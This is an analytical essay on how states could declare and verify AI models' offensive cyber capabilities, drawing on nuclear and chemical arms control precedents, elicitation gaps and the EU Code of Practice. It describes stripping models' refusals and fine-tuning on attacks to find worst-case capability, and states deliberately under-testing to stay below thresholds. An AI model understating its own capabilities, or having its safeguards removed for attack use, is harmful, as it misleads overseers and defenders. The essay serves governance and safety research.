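An inspector who had the full cooperation of a cyber tool's holder would learn nearly everything there was to know about the tool's present purpose. Some uncertainty would remain, since a government may keep an exploit without having decided what to do with it, and a company can't be sure how its customers will use its product. The same cooperation from the holder of an AI model would give the inspector test records, which can't show capabilities that testing hasn't revealed.

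Hickey contrasts AI models with missiles, whose location and range another state can learn, and writes that testers have to "reveal" a model's capabilities by experiment. He treats the resulting uncertainty as another reason states can't tell civilian AI from military AI, and mostly discusses what they don't know about each other. But a state has to experiment on its own models too, so it may be almost as uncertain about them as its rivals are.

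If a model's weights are public, a foreign team with a better scaffold may know more about what the model can do than the state that trained it and made the declaration. A declared capability score of 30 out of 100 can also become badly outdated because someone else publishes new software, whereas a declaration of defensive purpose becomes false only if the state changes its own plans.

This makes a wrong declaration much harder to interpret. Suppose that one declaration in ten comes from a lying state, and that half of those turn out to be wrong. Suppose also that an honest state's declaration of purpose turns out to be wrong 1% of the time, perhaps through a clerical error. The chance that a wrong declaration was a lie is then

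0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 85%

For capability levels, suppose that later work shows the declared figure to be too low for 80% of liars and 40% of honest states. The chance of a lie is now

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 18%

The rates are invented, and the answer depends on them. But if honest declarations often turn out to be too low, finding that a state's declaration was too low is only weak evidence of bad faith. Other parties might accuse an honest state of cheating, or excuse a dishonest one because its explanation was plausible.

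Penalties would not fix this. They can discourage a state from lying, but a state can't report what it doesn't know. If an agreement requires states to declare only their best known result, penalties could even encourage ignorance, because a state that would rather not declare a high result could stop testing while its best result is still low.

### A model that works for defenders

Both uncertainties arise when a state uses a model for defence. A national cyber agency might run a model over widely used open-source software and send the flaws it finds to the software's maintainers. The companies in Project Glasswing did similar work. The agency's scaffold would pick out promising files, and the model would look for flaws and try to build a working exploit for each, so that maintainers don't waste time on false alarms.

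Up to this point, an intelligence service preparing an attack could do the same work. As Burgers and Robinson point out, research on unknown flaws improves both weapons and defences. The uses diverge when someone decides whether to report a flaw or keep it secret. An inspector could count the reports and the patches that followed, but if the agency reported 90 flaws and secretly kept 10, that count would confirm the 90 without revealing the 10.

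The agency may also know little about how well the model can attack. For its own work, it needs to know how many real flaws the model finds and how many false alarms it raises. It has little reason to test whether the model could move through a defended network or stay hidden there. It could honestly declare the results it has and say nothing about attacks it has never tried.

Defensive work might even raise the model's latent capability, because every confirmed exploit leaves a record of a successful run. Wei and colleagues needed only a few dozen such records for self-training, and the agency could soon have thousands. The gain might be much smaller on real software than on the competition puzzles in that study, but the agency would have collected useful training material for an attack model without intending to build one.

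An honest agency could try to find out the worst that its model could do. To do so, it would have to remove the model's refusals, train it on attacks and give it the best offensive tools available. OpenAI did much of this with gpt-oss. A state that did the same in secret would look to other countries as if it were developing a weapon. The testing would make the state's declaration of the model's capabilities more accurate, but it would also make the state's declared purpose harder to believe.

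If the agency skips that work to avoid suspicion, its figure for the model's capability stays low and unreliable. Wassenaar's exemptions for defensive work let researchers share what they need to fix a flaw, but they don't help here because they don't require anyone to find out how capable the model is.

### Skilled hands and ordinary tools

Ordinary cyber tools also do more for skilled users. Nmap, a free network scanner, is of limited use to a beginner but very useful to an expert. No state knows how much its best operator could achieve with Metasploit, and it would be odd to declare the tool's capability as 30 out of 100. Programmers also don't always understand their own work. Bratus writes that there is generally no way to verify even whether they are "honestly mistaken" about what their programs do. On this view, people already didn't fully know what their software could do, and AI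 models have only made that more visible.

That is largely right, so there is no sharp division between tools whose power is known and models whose power is unknown. But much of what an expert adds to Nmap stays with the expert. Training another expert takes years, and a state has some idea of how many it employs. With a model, more of the improvement can be stored in a scaffold or fine-tuned weights, which anyone with access can copy. In RAND's second test, the human operator contributed almost nothing.

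Metasploit complicates this reply because it also packages expertise. Once a specialist has added an exploit to the library, beginners can use it. But the holder can look through the library's list of exploits and see which programs each one targets, and updates add new exploits to that list. Bratus's warning still applies, since a program may have behaviour that its authors never noticed, but the list gives a reasonable picture of what the tool currently offers. Model weights have no such list, so people have to discover a model's abilities by testing, and the results depend heavily on the tools and prompts they try.

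The difference is therefore one of degree, but it can still determine whether a declaration is useful. A state could declare a conventional tool by listing its functions and roughly estimating how many people can use it well. Rewriting a page of instructions would not usually double that estimate. To measure how much wider the range is for models, researchers could give novices and experts the same tasks, first with conventional tools and then with an AI agent.

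The range probably narrows when an expert does most of the work. When Provos steered Opus 4.6 by hand, he supplied knowledge the system lacked, much as an expert does with Metasploit. If he wrote that guidance into the scaffold's prompts, other people could use it without his experience.

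## How have earlier treaties dealt with capability held in reserve?

Arms control negotiators have dealt with unused capability before. A missile may carry fewer warheads than it can hold, a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for a bomb, and a chemical factory may be able to make poison gas. In each case, an inspector who records only what is there now will understate what the owner could have in a few months.

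### Counting warheads

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads. Missiles are fairly easy to count, but their warheads are hidden under the nose cone. Article III of the treaty, which appears in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, therefore counted every deployed missile of an existing type as carrying the number of warheads listed for that type in a shared database, however many it actually carried.

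The parties would count a new type of missile as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles that its owner had tested on it in flight. A reentry vehicle is the shell that protects one warhead as it descends through the atmosphere. Simulating the release of a vehicle also counted, so a state could not practice releasing ten warheads and declare only three.

A state might still test a large missile with very few warheads and add more later. START I guarded against this with a minimum that came from the missile's throw-weight, roughly the payload it can deliver. For new types that carried a single warhead or reused an existing design of front section, the attributed number n had to satisfy

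n ≥ 0.4 × throw-weight / weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested, rounded down

Suppose a missile has a throw-weight of 2,000 kg and its lightest reentry vehicle weighs 150 kg. The formula gives 5.33, so each missile counts as carrying at least five warheads, even if its owner has only tested it with one. The flight-test rule resembles declaring a model's best test score. The negotiators did not trust the flight-test count on its own, and they had a physical quantity they could use to correct it.

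New START, in force from 2011, replaced attributed warhead numbers with an actual count. Article III of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* bases the count on the reentry vehicles on deployed missiles, and Article XI lets inspectors visit bases to confirm the number.

The two rules give very different warhead counts for the Trident II, an American submarine missile. START I data from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, list 768 warheads for 96 missiles, or eight each. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists 981 warheads on 220 deployed missiles as of September 2022, or about 4.5 each.

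| Basis for the count | Warheads per missile | Total for 220 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Actually loaded (New START) | about 4.5 | 981 |
| Attributed (START I) | 8 | 1,760 |
| Highest capacity reported | 14 | 3,080 |

Under the older rule, the Tridents alone would have exceeded New START's limit of 1,550 warheads for the whole American force. The last row comes from TWZ, a defence news site, which says the missile can carry up to 14 warheads, depending on their type. If that is right, even START I's figure was an agreed number below the physical maximum.

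New START counted each bomber as one warhead, so 43 American bombers added 43 to the total. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that up to 800 nuclear weapons are available for them. The declared 43 was still correct and complete, because both governments had agreed to count that way and knew roughly what the count left out.

They could also estimate how long it would take to use the reserve. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that crews could load weapons stored at the bomber bases within days or weeks. Filling the submarines' missiles could add 800 to 900 warheads in theory, though 400 to 500 is more realistic. That would take many months because each submarine would have to return to port in turn. Putting missiles back into 50 empty silos would probably take several years.

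Counting warheads is more accurate than attribution, but it depends on inspectors. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, it stopped sharing data, and the State Department could say only that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to respect its main limits for another year without verification, and President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently gave no formal reply before the deadline. In November he met the leaders of China and Russia in Shenzhen. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports a pledge to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks but no arms control agreement. No treaty now stops either Russia or the United States from loading its spare warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports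 that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, has warned that Russia could pull ahead if both countries start loading them.

### A year's warning

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries let Iran keep enriching uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Centrifuges raise that share to a few per cent for power-station fuel and to about 90% for a weapon. The same centrifuges can do both, so any permitted enrichment programme leaves some weapons capability in reserve.

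The negotiators measured that reserve as breakout time. In *Uranium*, a chapter from a guide to the deal, this means the time Iran would need to produce 25 kg of U-235 in weapons-grade form, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. In simplified form,

t = W / (N × s)

where W is the enrichment work still to do, N the number of centrifuges and s the work that each one does in a month. W is smaller if a country starts with a larger stock of enriched uranium, or with uranium at a higher level of enrichment, because it has already done part of the work.

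The deal's text, UN Security Council (2016), limited all of these. For ten years Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges. For fifteen years it could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium gas, enriched to no more than 3.67%. It also had to store its surplus centrifuges under continuous IAEA monitoring. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), American negotiators had instructions to secure a breakout time of one year, and they could trade one limit against another, for example by allowing more uranium but fewer centrifuges.

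The published figures show roughly how much each input contributed. Before the deal, Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges installed and a breakout time of two to three months. The deal cut the number of centrifuges by a factor of 3.2, to about 6,100, including some that could not enrich uranium under its terms. That cut alone would lengthen breakout time to roughly six to ten months. The U.S. Department of Energy expected the full deal to lengthen it to at least a year. Most of the remaining difference comes from the requirement that Iran give up 98% of its enriched uranium.

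Breakout time also depends on the level of enrichment. Late in 2013, Iran had nearly the same number of centrifuges as in 2015, but its breakout time was only one to two months. At the time, it held 196 kg of gas enriched to nearly 20%, all of which it later diluted or converted to another form.

The estimate of Iran's breakout time had something like an elicitation gap. The one-year figure assumed that the centrifuges would keep performing at the level inspectors had observed, which was several times below their theoretical capacity. Some outside experts thought Iran could shorten the breakout time by a few months or more by improving the machines, rearranging them and bringing others out of storage. The deal partly addressed this by requiring Iran and the IAEA to agree on a way to measure the centrifuges' performance, and a significant improvement would have broken the limit.

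The estimate also left out the time Iran would have needed to turn the gas into metal and build a working weapon, which the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* puts at several months or longer. *Appendix D* adds that American intelligence agencies thought Iran would more likely use secret plants, which a calculation for declared plants doesn't cover.

A year mattered because it gave other governments time to notice and respond. JINSA (2022), an American group critical of the deal, argues that less than two months could be too little time to do so. The warning time was also temporary, because some of the limits would start to lapse after ten years. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019.

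### Judging chemicals by their purpose

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, could not put low limits on every dangerous chemical because industry needs many of them. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make common plastics. Article II of the convention therefore defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for one, counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The type and quantity must also fit that use.

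This condition about quantity gives inspectors something to measure. Thiodiglycol is used to make some inks and also mustard gas. If an ink company uses 20 tonnes a year and has 500 tonnes in store, the excess needs explaining, whatever the company says it intends. The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software had no such check, because nobody can infer a program's purpose from its quantity.

The convention also requires states to declare civilian plants that could be misused. It sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. The first covers nerve agents and other substances with almost no civilian use, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them combined. For chemicals on the other two, states must declare plants that exceed a yearly threshold, such as one tonne for thiodiglycol or 30 tonnes for phosgene. They must also declare many plants that make large quantities of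 unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could be converted to weapons production. International inspectors visit a selection of the declared plants.

The schedules can become outdated, but the purpose test covers chemicals that are not on them. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, yet using it as a weapon violates the convention. Members added the Novichok nerve agents to the first schedule only in 2019, after the 2018 attack in Salisbury, although they were already banned as weapons under the definition in Article II.

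In practice, the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection system is much better at checking declared plants than at finding hidden ones. A member state can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. A decade after Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013, inspectors were still finding gaps in the declaration.

### What a trained model lacks

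Physical limits made these reserves easier to manage. A missile can lift only a limited weight, a centrifuge can do only a limited amount of work each month, and a chemical plant needs a certain quantity of ingredients. These limits were not exact, as the Trident figures show, but the possible error was modest. If the missile can carry 14 warheads, START I's figure of eight was too low by a factor of 1.75.

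An engineer can estimate from a missile's throw-weight how many warheads it could lift, but a trained model has no equivalent measure. Inspectors can measure the model's file size exactly, and larger models are often more capable, but size does not limit what better tools can add. In the Naptime tests, tools and room to reason raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score on buffer overflow tasks about 35-fold, and nobody could have worked out the higher score from the weights. That factor is only roughly comparable to an increase in warheads, because a test score and a number of warheads are different kinds of quantity.

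Conversion was also well understood. Naval crews know how to load another warhead, and physicists can calculate how much work it takes to enrich uranium from 3.67% to 90%. Some ways of improving an AI model are equally familiar, but people keep inventing new ones, and a list of known methods is little help in predicting what the next one will add.

The delay before reserve capability can be used is also much shorter for AI. Wei and colleagues substantially improved a model with eight hours on one chip, and a user can switch to a better scaffold in minutes. JINSA considers two months barely long enough to react, and that is 180 times as long as eight hours. Outsiders would also have much less to see, since no submarine has to return to port.

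Delay was not essential in every case, however. New START's negotiators accepted that crews could load weapons onto bombers within days, presumably because each side knew the rough size of the other's reserve and had one of its own. A fast conversion may be tolerable if other parties can estimate the most it could add, but they cannot do this with an AI model.

The chemical approach has a different weakness when applied to AI. A company with 25 times as much thiodiglycol as it needs looks suspicious, but a single copy of a model's weights is enough for either a defensive agency or an attacker. Making more copies takes almost no effort, so counting them reveals little about anyone's plans.

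### Could the chips provide a ceiling?

AI models need chips to run, and inspectors can count chips much as they count centrifuges. Each chip processes a limited number of tokens per second, and McFadyen and colleagues found that longer cyber tasks need more tokens. A limit on inference hardware, the chips that run finished models, might therefore limit what a state could do with its models, even if nobody knew how capable those models were.

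Suppose that one chip processes 1,000 tokens a second and that one attempted attack uses 50 million tokens. Real speeds vary widely with the model and the set-up. At this speed, one chip takes about 14 hours per attempt, and 1,000 chips can make 1,728 attempts a day. If 30% of them succeed, that is about 518 successes a day. To keep successes to ten a day, a treaty would have to limit the state to about 20 chips, which no government with a data centre is likely to accept.

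The limit would have more effect on harder targets. If an attempt took 500 million tokens and succeeded 1% of the time, the same 1,000 chips would produce fewer than two successes a day. A hardware limit is therefore most useful if the most dangerous operations need huge numbers of tokens and still need them as models improve.

That may not last. The Iran deal required a way to measure each centrifuge's work, so that inspectors could notice an improvement. Inspectors might measure how many tokens a chip processes, but not how much a model achieves with each token. On Cybench, GPT-5.5 solved more tasks than DeepSeek v4 Flash with about a seventh as many tool calls per attempt. A state that replaced a model like DeepSeek v4 Flash with one like GPT-5.5 could raise its output without adding chips.

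Cutting computing hardware also affects the success of each attempt less than cutting centrifuges affected breakout time. If Iran had half as many centrifuges and the same uranium, it would need twice as long. In AISI's illustration, a model with half as many tokens per attempt would succeed about 25% of the time instead of 30%. A state with few chips could also give each attempt the full token budget and make fewer attempts.

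There is still a good case for borrowing from nuclear arms control, because its negotiators never needed to know the true maximum capability. They agreed on a number for the Trident that may have been too low and on a breakout estimate that experts disputed, then watched for changes. Parties to an AI agreement could likewise assume that every model of a certain kind is more capable than its test score, and revise the assumed capability as evidence came in. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the most thorough nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, although weaker earlier ones repeatedly missed secret facilities. It concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying compliance with rules on large-scale AI training need not be harder than problems states have already managed.

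The comparison holds up fairly well for the training Baker is writing about, which takes thousands of specialised chips. Such training needs scarce equipment, as enrichment does, and takes long enough for others to have a chance of noticing. But one of his example rules would stop a training run once the model's offensive cyber capability reached a set level on an objective benchmark. Monitoring the chips could help show whether the training had stopped, but not whether the benchmark had revealed everything the model could do.

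The lack of a known upper limit is a more serious problem for a model that already exists. States can accept an agreed number when they know roughly how wrong it could be and would have time to react if a state exceeded it. For the Trident missile, the worst case was a few thousand warheads, which crews would need months to load. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate for a trained model, and improving it may take only an afternoon. A limit on chips could still restrict how many networks a state attacks at once, but defenders would not learn from it how well protected a network must be to withstand one attack.

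## What would a declared capability level have to state, and could it be checked?

To repeat the test behind a declared score of 30 out of 100, foreign inspectors would need to know which model took it, in what system, and with how many tokens and attempts. To judge what an attacker might do, they would also want the state's estimate of how much more capability somebody else could get from the model. A state that declared all of this would be claiming only a result under stated conditions on a stated date.

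### The conditions attached to a score

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives testers a partial list of what to record: the model version, who was running it, the version of the test software, whether safeguards were on, and which settings they tried and discarded. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but not China. The guidance doesn't formally cover tests of AI agents, which include most serious cyber tests, though its drafters think many of the practices apply to them too.

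A cyber declaration would need more than that. The entries below are invented, and the results follow AISI's illustration of how success rises with the token budget.

| Field | Example entry | Could another party check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Fingerprint of the weights, and the numerical precision used to run them | Yes, with access to the file and the machine |
| Scaffold and tools | Version 3.2 of a named scaffold, with a debugger and a browser; no human help | Yes, if inspectors may see the code |
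| Safeguards | Refusals removed | Yes, by sending requests that the normal version refuses |
| Fine-tuning | Up to 100 GPU-hours on practice tasks | Partly, from training records |
| Inference budget | 2, 10 and 50 million tokens per attempt | Yes, from the logs |
| Attempts | One attempt per success rate; five-attempt rates listed separately | Yes, from the logs |
| Task set | 100 secret tasks, the longest taking an expert 12 hours | Yes, if inspectors may see the tasks |
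| Result | 5%, 17.5% and 30% at the three budgets | Yes, by running the test again, within sampling error |
| Date | Last run on 1 March | Yes, from the logs |
| Margin | Up to 48% for a user with ten times the largest budget | No, only by judging the reasoning and watching later results |
| Expiry | 1 September | Needs no check |
| Events that require a new test | New weights, a new scaffold, a published result above the margin, or a halving of token prices | Partly; a state can hide a new scaffold but not a public price |

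A fingerprint identifies the weights file but not how a computer runs it. Providers can save memory by storing the weights at lower precision, and they may limit how much text the model can process at once. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities at two providers for reasons like these. An inspector who matched the fingerprint could still get a lower score on a badly configured machine.

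A state would also have to keep older versions on its list. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, even though they score higher on average. Removing an older version when a better model arrived could therefore hide tasks that the older version did better.

The task set limits how precise any declared level can be. Testers who adjust their prompts on the same tasks they use for the reported score will overstate the result, so the Network recommends tuning on one group of tasks and scoring on another, with 20% to 30% held back for scoring as a starting point. A set of 100 tasks would then leave at most 30 for scoring. If the true success rate were 20% and each of those 30 tasks were run once, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere from about 6% to 34% through sampling error alone. Distinguishing levels a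 few percentage points apart would require a far larger test, or a fixed list of tasks with many runs of each.

Tests can also be too easy to measure the most capable models. When AISI published its trend for cyber time horizons, the longest task in its set was 12 hours, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. Its later estimate of 14 hours for the best models exceeds that, unless AISI has since added longer tasks. A declaration should give the difficulty of the hardest task next to the score, so that readers can tell whether a high score came from a capable model or an easy test.

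The margin is the hardest field to fill in. Part of it can be calculated from the results. At about 5.4 points per doubling, a user with ten times the largest budget would gain another 18 points, which gives the 48% in the table. That figure assumes the trend continues well beyond the tested range, and it leaves out any gains from a better scaffold or further training. A state that can't estimate those gains should say so, because combining everything into one round number would hide which part of the margin had evidence behind it.

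How soon a declaration should expire depends on what it covers. If it covers one frozen model, the main reasons to test again are better tools and cheaper tokens. When the price of tokens halves, the same budget buys twice as many, and the model in the example gains 5.4 points. A declaration that covers a state's best model goes out of date faster. AISI estimated that the time horizon of the leading models, measured with 2.5 million tokens per task, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate the time horizon would grow almost sixfold in a year, so annual reports like those for nuclear material would be too infrequent.

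### A threshold between two budgets

Suppose an agreement imposes extra duties on any model that solves at least 20% of a set of hard cyber tasks. The threshold is invented, and the agreement doesn't mention a token budget. Using AISI's illustration, the model crosses the threshold at

T = 2 million × 25^((20 − 5) / (30 − 5)) = 2 million × 25^0.6 ≈ 13.8 million tokens

A tester who stops at 2 million tokens records 5%, and one who stops at 10 million records 17.5%. Both would honestly report that the model is below the threshold. A third tester who allows 50 million tokens would find it well above the threshold. Based on the running costs AISI reports, an attempt at the token limit where the model crosses the threshold would probably cost less than $20.

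Adding "with 10 million tokens" to the agreement would settle the legal question but not the security question, since attackers would not keep to the limit. A curve of results against budget is more informative than a single score, which can't distinguish models that improve at different rates as the budget grows. The invented model gains about 5.4 points with each doubling of the budget. Another model might also score 5% at 2 million tokens but gain only one point per doubling, so it would need 15 doublings, or about 65 billion tokens, to reach 20%.

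The curve also gives some warning of what better software could do. If a new scaffold let the first model reach the same results with half the tokens, the crossing would move from 13.8 million tokens to about 6.9 million. A state that had published the whole curve would already have shown how close the model was, while a state that had published only the 5% figure would appear to have been badly wrong.

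McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a function of computing time, along with the test procedure. They add that an apparent plateau may come from a limit on turns or running time that stopped the model while it was still making progress. A declaration would therefore need to state why its runs ended. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough to show whether the hardest task a model can solve stops changing as computing time increases. If results are still rising at the largest budget tested, the final result is only a lower limit on the model's capability.

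Token budgets also affect comparisons over time. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Two governments testing the same models could disagree about how fast the danger was growing because they used different budgets.

### What the European code and company policies require

The closest thing to a legal standard for elicitation is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission accepts as a way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance by other means, and the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

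*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Developers must reduce the risk of under-elicitation, for example by fine-tuning the model and adapting computing time, scaffolding and tools. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the potential misusers they are worried about, and test the model with the kinds of tools it will have in normal use. Test teams need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing time for long and repeated runs, and enough working time, which the Code suggests should be at least 20 business days for most methods.

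These rules cover several fields of the invented declaration without fixing any values. The meaning of "state of the art" changes as methods improve, which keeps the duty current but makes a past test hard to judge. The elicitation rule also does not specify how skilled or well funded the misusers are. The Code is more precise in its security rules, which describe an attacker comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with attack infrastructure already in place. A declaration could use a similar description to specify whose best result its margin is meant to cover. It would still need a separate, and much less certain, estimate for an intelligence service.

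The Code also treats versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as the same model. Its risk assessment covers the most advanced versions, including those with few or no safeguards, and the widely used ones. A state that followed this approach could not declare only the safeguarded version it offers to the public.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures with the Code's elicitation requirement. Its entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, notes flexible token limits in the cyber tests. METR's (2025) example safety policy for a hypothetical developer adds trigger points for new light and full tests during development and after release, which are close to the last field in the table.

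Companies mostly describe their thresholds in words. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists them in a report on managing cyber risk. The recurring themes are substantial help for people with little expertise and complete attacks without human involvement. But Amazon's threshold involves a moderately skilled person finding valuable new vulnerabilities, while Meta's first one is the automated compromise of a well-protected company network, so the same model could cross one and not the other.

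The Forum advises companies to combine several kinds of test before deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, because no single result is likely to be enough. It also acknowledges that developers elicit their models' capabilities in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Most of the policies say little about highly skilled, well-funded attackers. Those attackers matter most for an agreement between states, so governments couldn't simply adopt the companies' thresholds.

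### Two statements about Astra

One public example comes from OpenAI's policy, under which a model reaches the Critical cyber level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, a model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The company had decided this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

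By 18 August, OpenAI was saying that Astra "may meet" the threshold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, it designated Astra Critical (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

The "cannot rule out" statement in August means the evidence doesn't show that the model's capability is below Critical. The September designation means the testers have seen enough successes to conclude that it is at Critical or above. Better elicitation could overturn a claim that a model is below Critical, but it could not overturn either of these statements.

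The evidence for the designation was a set of successes. Astra scored 100% on *ExploitBench*, which tests models on known flaws in Chrome's V8. Because Astra might have been trained on the test material, OpenAI built a newer version with 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led work, it found unknown vulnerabilities in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. These results are hard to explain away if OpenAI's own account of them is accurate.

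The September statement is still incomplete as a declaration because its text does not specify the scaffold, token limit or number of attempts for these results, although OpenAI promised more detail in a system card. It does specify that the displayed results came from Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives selected defenders wider access, and not from the default version. That condition is important because Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards.

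The August statement was vaguer but came 25 days earlier. OpenAI acted on it by tightening its security, pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls, and saying it would bring in government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. A treaty could attach duties to a statement in the same words, so the parties would not have to wait for proof.

Upper limits on capability are so hard to establish that a cautious state could honestly say "cannot rule out" about almost any strong model. The statement is informative only if the state also says which models it does rule out and why. OpenAI had done part of this by assessing its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level. A state that wanted to avoid the extra duties could instead keep its tests too short to raise any doubt. An agreement would need to make precautionary treatment the default for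 models above a certain size or general ability, and ask the state to justify any exception.

### Who runs the test

If the declaring state runs the test, it has the weights, the tools and the people who know them best, but it may also prefer a low score. The conditional format exposes some kinds of weak effort, such as a token limit of only 2 million or a scaffold without a debugger. It doesn't show whether the engineers failed to try an obvious prompt or whether the state assigned its weakest team.

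Inspectors could test the model themselves, but a serious attempt would require running it without safeguards, fine-tuning it, and giving it long runs on suitable computers. The Code requires companies to give comparable access to qualified outside testers, with exceptions, such as for a model no riskier than one already assessed as safe. Those testers must agree to protect confidential information and maintain security procedures. A state would be giving the same access to a rival, and a rival that copied the weights would gain the capability the agreement was meant to control.

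Even with access to the model's weights, inspectors might not be able to check the declared level. If the concern is what the state's own cyber service could do with the model, a proper test would include that service's private exploits and attack software. These tools can lose their value once others learn of them, because the target's maker can fix the flaw. The state would therefore have a strong reason to withhold them, and inspectors would then measure what the model can do for a less capable user.

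Good testing practice adds to the exposure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to keep full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and actions, and to read the failed runs for bugs and unexpected refusals. In a cyber test, those logs would show in detail how the state attacks computer systems. Inspectors may also not want the state to see their tasks or methods. The Code addresses a similar problem by forbidding developers to store or analyse outside testers' inputs without permission.

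### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) summarises Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare. A state needs enough transparency to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. This problem is worst when states can't learn enough from outside and inspectors must enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

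Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring technology can deepen this trade-off. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare large AI training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. The agreement is meant to provide warning, so both sides may continue developing models. To check the declarations, inspectors might collect data on chips, power and network traffic. Software that finds a hidden training run in those data can also be used to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly the country could mobilise its computers. In ten years, better software may reveal still more from the same data.

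This could prevent a deal. Suppose inspectors need six kinds of record to be confident and the inspected state will release eight, so they can agree. Better software might let the inspectors manage with five. But if it also extracts so much from each record that the state will now release only four, no set of records would satisfy both sides.

Daley adds domestic politics to the argument. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can cite that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. His historical example is the nuclear test ban negotiations of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake,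 and each government chose its number by making a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on history and reasoning, without any measurement of how often the harmful effect outweighs the benefit. Daley acknowledges that better sensors can also let states check more from a distance. He is writing about monitoring training, which he considers a feasible warning sign but not a measure of capability. His argument probably applies more strongly to capability tests, because the logs of a cyber test show how a state attacks and which targets it can break, which is more revealing than the amount of work shown by records of chip use.

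A large enough lead would also weaken the case for any monitoring. Daley notes that a state that expected its advantage to last would have little reason to warn its rival.

### Joint tests, neutral sites and sealed results

To address some of these problems, Daley proposes that countries test the methods together before anyone negotiates over them. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and trying out ideas that negotiators later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. For AI he proposes much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises or with each country running the same exercise separately. States could do this for cyber tests on an open-weight model, which contains no national secrets, and compare their scores. If two competent teams got 15% and 45% from the same weights, both governments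 would learn that a single declared figure is a poor measure of a model's capability.

The nuclear precedent shows that rivals can build a shared technical basis without first agreeing on policy. It is weaker evidence on whether they would test their secret models together. The international network's shared guidance is a step toward joint testing among governments that mostly cooperate already, but no rival states appear to have publicly tested a model's offensive capability together to verify a declaration.

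At a neutral facility, which neither side would control, the state would supply its model and scaffold, the inspectors would supply the tasks, and the test would run on isolated computers. Each side would have to trust that the other had not hidden a recording device in the hardware and that the host could keep out both intelligence services. The state would also have to let its weights leave its own facilities. Fingerprints could show that the tested file matched the declared one, but not that the state had no better model elsewhere. For AI capability tests, this arrangement is still a proposal, and hostile states are not known to have demonstrated it.

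A sealed test would try to avoid trusting a host by revealing only the result. It could work as follows:

1. The state gives the inspectors fingerprints of its weights and scaffold. The inspectors give the state a fingerprint of their secret tasks, so that neither side can substitute something else later.
2. Both sides load their material in encrypted form onto a machine that they have examined together.
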